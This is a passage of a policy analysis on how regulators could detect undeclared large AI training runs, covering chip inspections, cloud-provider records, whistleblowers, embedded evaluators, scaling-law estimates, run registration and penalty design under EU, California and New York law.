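Take a developer with 100,000 registered H100s, of which 1,000 are exempt. Suppose also that power records, satellites and purchase records would probably reveal any hidden cluster of more than 2,000 H100s. Over a year, at 40% utilisation, the verifier could miss:

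| Where the computation takes place | Largest amount likely to escape notice |
|---|---|
| Monitored chips, with about 250 inspections a year (H = 3 × 10^25) | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 exempt chips | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| A hidden cluster of 2,000 chips | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total | 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

This regime would just about work for the American thresholds but not for the European one, even with more inspections. If inspectors checked every monitored chip and missed nothing, the exempt and hidden chips could still do 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, nearly as much as model C took. To bring the floor down to 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to keep the combined number of exempt and hidden chips below about 790, even with perfect knowledge of all the others.

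The numbers in the table also differ in quality. The number for monitored chips comes from a formula with a stated 90% chance of detection, if the logging works. The number for exempt chips is a policy choice that a regulator can change. The 2,000 hidden chips are an assumption that a verifier would find hard to test, because it has no record of the clusters it has missed.

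## Cloud providers, staff and other outside sources

Other people usually know something about a large training run. A cloud company may have rented out the chips, engineers did the work, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. These people could reveal model C, or at least give a regulator a reason to send one company an information request or to look harder at a building already found through satellite pictures or power records.

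### What a cloud company can see

Developers often rent their chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To bill a customer, the cloud company has to record which chips the customer used and for how long. It usually also knows how much power and network capacity the work took. Two proposals would let regulators use these records. Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 that cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Heim and others suggested in 2024 that cloud companies also report what kind of work those customers do, and how much of it.

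Under an identification scheme like the one Erben and colleagues describe, the cloud company would collect details of a customer's corporate structure, ultimate owners and reasons for wanting so much computing. In Egan and Heim's version, according to Ansari, the company would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. An efficient developer, at 60% utilisation, could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 4.6 million H100-hours, so the first warning would have to come well before that. Model C, which used 28 million H100-hours, would have set off every warning.

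The hardware a customer rents is a better indication of training than chip-hours alone, which don't show that the customer was training a model. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for months is probably training something. Ansari also cites software that used data such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. However, nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

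The size of the run is harder to establish, since chips and time only give an upper limit. If C had run on 16,384 rented chips for 71 days, the cloud company could report that the run used at most 6 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 60% utilisation. The company would report the same figure for a customer that used those chips for 71 days to answer chatbot users. Such a report gives the regulator good reason to question the developer, who would still have to explain what the chips were used for.

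Few laws require such reporting. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, directed American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines and to report the training to the Secretary of Commerce. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is workable. That seems too strong a conclusion, because the Department of Commerce had only proposed the detailed rules when the order was revoked. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act includes such a duty.

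Europe would also have trouble enforcing one. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need either the cooperation of other governments or a law that applies beyond its borders. They suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof of compliance. Those records would be a good way to confirm the size of model A, but a developer hiding C wouldn't ask for the records of the cluster that trained it.

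Cloud records are least useful when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own cluster, so neither received an outside bill for chip time. Separate companies can also have close financial ties. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same in OpenAI, so each would lose money if its report got the customer into trouble.

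A developer can also divide its work between providers. If five cloud companies each hosted a fifth of C, each would see 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. All five records would be accurate, but nobody would add them up. A regulator could do so if it received reports on smaller customers. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOP spread evenly over five companies, it would need reports on every customer using at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.4 million H100-hours. It would also have to recognise that the five accounts had the same owner, which is why the two proposals work better together.

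Baker and colleagues mention financial audits as a supplement. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for C would cost $56 million, and an auditor might notice if the developer couldn't explain a payment that large. A run on chips the developer already owns adds little to its accounts apart from the cost of electricity.

### Evidence from tax returns

Nobody has measured how reports from cloud companies would change developers' honesty. Tax authorities have measured something similar, because some income reaches them through a third party as well as through the taxpayer. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published these estimates in October 2024 as part of its projections for tax year 2022:

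| What the IRS hears from others | Typical income | Share that taxpayers misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Payer reports the income and withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| Payer reports the income | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Payer or broker reports part of the picture | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Profits of sole traders, rents | 55% |

An AI developer that trains on its own chips is like the sole trader in the bottom row, because the regulator can learn about the run only from the developer. Reports from cloud companies would make a very large difference if they worked as well as reports from banks.

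There are several reasons to expect less. The people in each row differ in more than how their income is reported. Someone who runs a cash business has more chances to hide income than a salaried teacher, and perhaps a different attitude to tax, so some of the gap between 1% and 55% would remain even if the reporting were identical. The figures also include honest mistakes, which are common among small traders who keep their own books. They rest largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and the IRS has to estimate how much income its auditors missed.

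Employers also have more reason to report than cloud companies do. An employer deducts wages from its taxable profit, so it loses money if it helps an employee hide them. A cloud company gains nothing by reporting a customer and may lose that customer's business. Tax reports are also easier to match. The IRS can compare a dollar figure on an employer's form with one on a tax return, using the same taxpayer number, whereas 28 million chip-hours could be one reportable run or a year of serving customers.

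Tax misreporting rates describe many millions of returns, and a tax authority can tolerate a rate of 6%. Only a few dozen companies train models above 10^25 FLOP, and one large omission could matter more than accurate declarations from all the others. These companies also have lawyers and reputations that most sole traders don't, so their starting rate of omission may be far below 55%. The tax figures are decent evidence that third-party reports improve compliance, but they don't show how large the improvement would be among AI companies.

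### What staff know

Employees can see things that no billing record contains, including what a run was for and whether the company meant to report it. The number of people who might talk is large. Baker and colleagues counted the names listed in the technical papers for three well-known models or model families:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, without Microsoft's staff) | 85 | 287 |
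| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies didn't define a contributor in the same way, and the lists probably leave out people who build and maintain the data centres. Still, a run the size of C would traditionally have involved hundreds of people. If each of n people independently has probability p of reporting it, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

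If p is 1%, a group of 529 would produce at least one report 99.5% of the time, while a group of 20 would do so 18% of the time. The real chance is lower than the formula gives, because colleagues influence each other and a developer with something to hide would choose people it trusted. The developer might not need many people, because it would already have done the hard work of building the training software for A and B, and a small team could reuse that software for C.

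Baker and colleagues add that AI may further reduce the number of people involved as it takes over software engineering and research. They suggest in a footnote that the rules could require AI systems doing engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone at the company could remove this behaviour, but would then be another potential witness.

Most of the engineers who worked on C also wouldn't know that anything was wrong. They would know the model existed, but not whether the company's lawyers had notified the European Commission. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has declared. This would take little effort, and anyone who had worked on an undeclared model could notice that it was missing from the list.

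#### Legal protection

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation and covers contractors, former staff and people who work for suppliers, so a technician at a cloud company could qualify. The Commission's AI Office has had an encrypted channel for reports since November 2025. However, the directive operates through the national laws of EU members, so it is unclear how much it could protect an engineer who loses a job in San Francisco, where much of the relevant knowledge is.

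California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The staff who operate a cluster are probably the most likely to notice an odd gap in its schedule. They would have to rely on California's general labour law, which protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of a statute.

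The larger difficulty in California is that an engineer may have no violation to report. The transparency report isn't due until deployment, so it may be legal not to disclose an unreleased model above 10^26 FLOP. An engineer at a company that has failed to notify the European Commission has a much clearer case.

Neither law pays for information. Baker and colleagues list financial rewards among the ways to encourage reports, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large securities fraud cases. An AI engineer with a high salary and valuable shares has a lot to lose by speaking up, so a modest reward might not persuade them to report.

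The best-known disclosures so far have been about matters other than unreported training runs. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Baker and colleagues cite press coverage of the complaint as evidence that AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. The complaint shows that some employees will take a grievance to the authorities and that a contract can keep others quiet for years.

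#### Interviews

Verifiers could interview randomly selected staff rather than wait for a volunteer, and ask each of them a short, agreed list of questions, such as which large runs they had worked on that year. Employees who wanted to protect the company would have to lie consistently, which gets harder as the group grows. Baker and colleagues also want regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers, to make it harder for an employer to suppress reports. If everybody has these meetings, attending one doesn't mark an employee as a whistleblower.

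Interviews could expose trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues would limit them to a narrow subject. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing the technology because governments could abuse it. They rate both interviews and whistleblower programmes as simple and nearly ready to use, but say nobody can know in advance how effective they would be. A state secretly training a model might use only a few carefully vetted people and watch them closely.

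Rival states' intelligence agencies would look for the same information without asking permission. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. This kind of evidence is hard for third parties to check, and the intelligence agency that holds it can withhold it.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes,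 though it can require redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

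In principle, evaluators inside the company are well placed to notice an undeclared run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, during training and internal use. That is also when an undeclared model would exist. Whether anyone would notice it depends on what the company has agreed to show them:

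| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Would it come across model C? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and AI research, using internal tools | Perhaps, if the tools show how the clusters are used |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run to date | Only if C were that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control in training, tests or internal use | Perhaps, if staff were using C |
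| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of alignment, with access to a handful of models | Only if C were one of them |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Only if it monitored that run |

The last column is a judgement based on the published scopes. None of the agreements asks the evaluators to check whether the company has listed all its runs. OpenAI mostly decides which runs and models its evaluators look at. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as letting METR set its own priorities "within the selected run" in the first phase. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the Transluce team can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and a regulator might at least be able to use that to decide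 where to look.

The same dependence existed earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company had to identify those models itself, so an evaluator that asks for a company's best model and receives the second best may have no way of knowing.

#### What evaluators may tell

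An evaluator's first hint of C would probably come in conversation, when an engineer mentioned an unfamiliar model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, which is enough time for many such conversations. But under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

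Anthropic's arrangement allows conclusions that the company may not welcome. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other developers move faster.

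When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. If an evaluator noticed an undeclared run, its finding would therefore be the kind of information the company is most inclined to redact.

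Besides publishing, an evaluator could go to a regulator, and the EU's whistleblower directive might protect one who did, since it covers contractors. But all of this access is voluntary, and a company that disliked the result could offer less next time. The agreements would be much more useful for finding undeclared runs if they gave evaluators the company's list of declared runs to compare with the clusters' schedules, and an explicit right to report any mismatch to the regulator. The comparison would take evaluators little time, and the schedules need not appear in any public report.

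### Clues in the model

Language models improve in a fairly regular way as developers train them with more computation, a pattern described by scaling laws. Erben and colleagues suggest using these laws in reverse, to estimate a model's training computation from its performance. They think this method, which needs no information from the developer, could suit spot checks on models that developers have declared as well below the threshold.

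In one widely used scaling law, which Kaplan and others published in 2020, a model's prediction error (its loss) falls slowly as training computation C rises:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that researchers estimate from smaller models. Ten times as much computation reduces the loss by only 11%. Turning the formula round gives

C = C₀ ÷ loss^20,

so any error in the loss grows enormously. Measuring the loss 1% too low makes the computation look 22% larger than it was, and a 5% error changes the estimate by a factor of more than two and a half. Losses are also comparable only on the same text and with the same way of dividing it into tokens. Companies often don't let outsiders see the probabilities needed to calculate the loss, in which case the regulator has to work from scores on standard tests, which adds another uncertain step.

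In one version of the earlier example, the developer released C and declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^25. By this formula, C's loss would be about 7% lower than the declared figure implies. A careful regulator might notice the difference, but the developer could reply that it had found a better way to train. Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an honest developer whose methods were 17 months ahead of the regulator's reference models would produce the same result. Developers keep their best methods secret, so the regulator couldn't easily tell which explanation was true. The recent news about Claude's training computation suggests that large efficiency gains are a believable excuse.

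Distillation also weakens the inference from performance to training computation, since a student model can perform far better than its own computation would predict. An unexpectedly good student does suggest that a lot of computation took place somewhere, perhaps in a teacher that the developer never declared. But the teacher might equally belong to another company, or the developer might have found good training text that was publicly available. Performance also depends on how long a model runs on each answer, so two copies of the same model can get quite different scores.

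These errors mostly make a model look as if it took more compute to train than it did. A surprisingly high score is better used as grounds for requesting training records, because a regulator that treated it as proof of a violation would end up accusing the most efficient developers. If C only writes training data for other models inside the company, the regulator can test those models but cannot query C.

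## Duties and penalties that make omission costly

Even with all this evidence, regulators would sometimes miss model C. They can still influence whether the developer hides it, because that decision depends partly on what the developer must sign beforehand and what it would lose if somebody found out.

### Registering a run before it starts

California doesn't require a developer's first report about a model until deployment, so a training run may go unreported for months before it counts as an omission. If developers had to register large runs in advance, an unregistered run would be a breach from its first day. A regulator that heard about one from an engineer or a cloud company could check the register instead of guessing whether the developer planned to report the run later.

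Erben and colleagues compare six points at which a developer could notify the regulator:

| Point in development | Timing | What the developer knows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough design, most computation available | Very uncertain |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Design, approximate size, amount of data | Computation still uncertain |
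| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and settings | Method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips | Little time for regulators to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements | Developer has already committed the money |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Exact computation | Too late to prevent anything |

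They prefer that notice be due when the developer commits its resources. By then the developer has finished its scaling experiments (small runs that predict how the large one will behave) and can estimate the total computation with confidence, but it hasn't yet used most of it. Earlier notice would give regulators more time, but it would also fill the register with plans that companies later dropped.

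The notice would list the chips and their network, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest plausible duration, and a timetable. These details would also help regulators look for other runs. If the developer registers run A for 35 days and run B for 53, and the cluster's power use shows another 71 days of heavy work, the regulator can ask what the cluster was running on those days.

A developer that updates a model continuously has no single moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that it give notice when it adopts a training plan it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

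The EU's two-week rule is already close to this proposal. New York will register companies rather than individual training runs. Registration is open, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

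### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has more experience with registration than any other field. A drug company can run several trials of a drug and publish only the ones that went well. But American companies that want approval for a drug have to send their trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency has a list of trials to compare with those published in medical journals.

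Erick Turner and colleagues made that comparison for 12 antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). The FDA's files contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients:

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

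A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive. According to the FDA, 51% were.

Turner and colleagues could measure the omissions because the FDA had a second list. The FDA had it all along, but companies still left 23 of the trials unpublished. A confidential register lets the regulator notice an omission, but nobody else learns of it unless the regulator acts. The comparison also couldn't reveal any trials that companies had kept from the FDA, which would be the medical equivalent of model C.

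*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart treatments, all funded by an American government institute, from before and after registration became normal. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Researchers had publicly registered the 25 later trials and named the main outcome in advance, and only 2 of these (8%) reported such a benefit. Twelve of the 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers in earlier decades could have presented as the main result.

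A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this drop registration caused. Ordinary heart care improved over the same decades, which left new treatments less room to do better, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor a change in the use of placebos explained the drop. But 55 trials is a small sample, and the study is about researchers who chose which outcome to emphasise, not researchers who hid whole trials. It is decent evidence that committing to a plan in advance limits selective reporting, but much weaker evidence that a register would reveal hidden training runs.

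Registration of clinical trials spread fastest once researchers risked being unable to publish in leading journals. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon refuse to publish unregistered trials. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of trials on the main American register rose by 73% in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714. AI developers don't depend on journals in this way, but most need access to customers.

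### A duty to account for everything

#### A signed statement

A senior executive could sign a statement each year that the developer and its affiliates had carried out no training run above the threshold except those listed. Leaving out C would then require a named person to make a false statement, which they might refuse to sign. Staff and auditors would also have a precise claim to compare with what they knew, though the statement itself wouldn't make C any easier to detect.

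American law already holds executives personally responsible for their companies' accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives of listed companies must certify financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

None of the three AI laws requires a statement that the list of runs is complete. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early version of the vetoed bill, would have required a new state division to review developers' annual certification reports. The National Law Review describes an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act that prohibited misleading "omissions" in a developer's documents. That word doesn't appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which prohibits only certain false or misleading statements and exempts reasonable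 ones made in good faith. New York's new AI office could perhaps still require a list of runs through its power over the disclosure statement.

The EU comes closest to penalising omission itself. The European Commission's *Article 101* text allows fines for incomplete answers to an information request, as well as for the underlying breach, but the Commission has to make the request first. If it asked which models had generated training data for model A, and the developer left out an undeclared teacher model, the incomplete answer would itself be an offence.

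An executive at a large company may not know about every run, especially if AI agents can start training jobs themselves. The statement would therefore need to use a fixed rule for counting runs and describe how the company searched its records.

#### Unexplained time and refusals

Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a state has broken the substantive rules if it refuses to cooperate. They suggest that AI agreements could allow the same presumption, or could make refusal itself a breach. The EU takes the second approach and can fine a developer for withholding documents or access to a model. The maximum fine is the same as for failing to notify the Commission of a model, so a developer with a lot to hide might still prefer to refuse.

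A regulator could extend the presumption to chip time that a developer can't explain. No current AI law does this, and a strict version would be unfair because even the optimistic forecast for compute accounting leaves an error of about 6%, which would put every large developer in breach. It seems better to penalise bad record-keeping in its own right, and to presume a hidden run only when the unexplained chip time is well above the normal error and is enough for a run above the threshold. The developer should then be able to rebut the presumption, for example with power readings that show its chips were idle.

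#### No deployment without a documented origin

Cankaya lists rules that rival states might agree on. Developers would report AI systems during and after training, and each system would need approval before deployment, even for internal use. A developer could then not legally earn money from a model with no recorded history. Covering internal use matters because the developer might never release a model like C.

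No such general rule exists. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the European Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A missing notice would probably not be enough by itself.

| Duty | Already in law | Still a proposal |
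|---|---|---|
| Register runs before training | EU notice within two weeks of knowing | A fixed trigger when the developer commits resources |
| Declare the list complete | EU fines for incomplete answers | A signed annual statement |
| Explain chip time and cooperate | EU fines for refusing requests | Presuming a breach after a refusal or a large unexplained remainder |
| Document a model's origin before use | Emergency EU bans; New York's registration of companies | Approval of each model |

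#### Small companies and concentrated power

These duties would be hardest on small companies, which have fewer lawyers and less reliable records. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million, and expect prices to fall by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate the same run would cost about $2.8 million after three years.

California and New York reduce this burden with their $500 million revenue threshold. New York counts affiliates' revenue too, so a large company can't become exempt by training its models in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of capacity, because a new company could have billions from investors and nothing to sell yet. An exemption based on spending on computation would work better.

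The objection about power is more serious. A government that can refuse to list a model can decide who sells AI, and with a register of planned runs it could see every major project in the industry. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Limiting the approval test to whether a model's history is complete would also help. An official who disliked the political slant of a model's answers, for example, would then have no legal ground to block it.

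### When omission pays

For a developer that cares only about money, hiding a run pays if

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

By leaving a run out of its declaration, a developer gains only what it saves by avoiding the duties, such as the cost of safety tests or a delay before release. This is less than the value of the model, because the developer could have trained the same model openly.

In an example with invented figures, a company with annual turnover of 10 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above all three thresholds, and releases it without any of the required notices or reports. Skipping them lets the company release the model a month earlier, which is worth 30 million, and the chance of detection is 30%. For simplicity, a euro equals a dollar.

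The maximum fine in the EU is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 30% | Chance of detection needed to deter |
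|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 300 million | 90 million | 10% |
| SB 53, one violation | 1 million | 0.3 million | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, first violation | 1 million | 0.3 million | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, ten violations | 28 million | 8.4 million | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the fine is below the gain even if detection is certain. Under the American laws, this company would still profit even if it confessed on the day of release and paid the maximum fine. The maximum European fine would easily deter it, but the Commission may impose a lower one and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

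Both American laws originally had higher maximum penalties. Lawmakers reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives New York's earlier limits as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, or $280 million for ten violations. Both states' main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A company with revenue of $400 million must still publish a transparency report, but those clauses set no fine if it doesn't.

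Other losses can matter more than the fine. If a regulator could take the model off the market for six months, and the model earned $1 billion a year, detection would cost the company another $500 million. A 6% chance of detection would then be enough to deter a gain of $30 million, even with a fine as low as California's. A ban on models without a documented origin could therefore deter omission far more than a moderate increase in fines. Damage to the company's reputation would also be a deterrent, but nobody can predict how large it would be.

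The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but for continuing conduct that period starts only when the conduct stops. A failure to notify arguably continues until the developer sends the notice, so evidence from old logs or former employees could still lead to a fine long after the run. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the cumulative chance is 41% after five years and 65% after ten.

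All this assumes deliberate concealment, but fines may also make honest companies count more carefully, since the EU can punish negligent violations as well as intentional ones. A government that wants a secret military model won't be deterred by a fine on one of its own companies.

### Combining several checks

A regulator doesn't have to rely on one source of evidence. If several checks are independent and could all expose the same run, the chance that at least one does so is

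1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where each p is the chance that one check succeeds. Four checks that each catch 30% of hidden runs would together catch

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%.

This is the main argument for using many imperfect checks, but it fails if they share a weakness. Suppose that in half of all cases the developer can defeat all four, perhaps because they all rely on a cluster schedule that it has falsified. In the other half, each check works 60% of the time. Each still catches 30% overall, but together they catch

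0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4) ≈ 49%.

Adding more checks of the same kind could never raise this above 50%. Three audits of the developer's own database are therefore less useful than one audit and a power meter that the developer doesn't control. Baker and colleagues describe their six groups of methods as "largely independent". That is plausible for chips and whistleblowers, which would usually fail for different reasons, but power meters and network taps installed by the same contractor might fail together.

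The formula also applies only to checks on the same hiding place. A sensor on a known cluster does not raise the chance of finding a secret cluster.

### What to do with ambiguous findings

False alarms add up as well. If each of the four checks wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, and these errors are independent, 1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19% of honest developers will trigger at least one alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 declarations omit a run. The checks will flag about 24 of those 50 (the 49% above) and about 176 of the 950 honest ones. Only 12% of the alarms will be correct, so a regulator that treated every alarm as a violation would mostly punish honest developers.

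Ignoring ambiguous alarms would be a mistake too. Cankaya worries that a party that cheats could dismiss any anomaly as a malfunction. He proposes that the parties test the system to learn its usual errors and agree in advance on how to investigate. The investigation should determine whether the cause was a technical error or deliberate evasion.

Baker and colleagues list five responses, from mild to severe:

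1. Ask the developer for clarification.
2. Investigate the suspicious site, project or staff more closely, for example by sampling more chips.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the rules normally allow.
4. Demand that the developer turn off some or all of its clusters while the investigation continues.
5. Impose part of the penalty, or impose it with some probability.

A closer investigation can quickly improve the evidence. Suppose it confirms 80% of the hidden runs that reach it and wrongly confirms 2% of the honest cases, for reasons unrelated to the original alarms. About 19 hidden runs and three or four honest developers remain, so around 85% of the accusations are correct. That is much better, but still not enough for a large fine without a hearing. Under the EU's procedure, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission can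 reopen a closed case if the decision relied on incomplete information.

Signed declarations would work best if developers could correct honest mistakes with little or no penalty. A company that declares its list of runs complete in January and reports a forgotten run in March shouldn't face the same fine as one that waits for an inspector to find it. Otherwise it would have a reason to keep quiet. Regulators could reduce or waive the penalty for corrections made before an investigation starts, and keep the full penalty for everyone else.

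Partial penalties suit agreements between states better than domestic law. Baker and colleagues propose them to deter states from committing many small, deniable violations. A court would probably not let a regulator collect 30% of a fine because a company was 30% likely to be guilty. But the regulator could fine the company for a breach it can prove, such as missing records.

Turning off clusters is expensive, even for a short time. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 chips for a week costs about $34 million, so a precautionary pause in California could cost an innocent company more than the penalties for 33 violations of SB 53.
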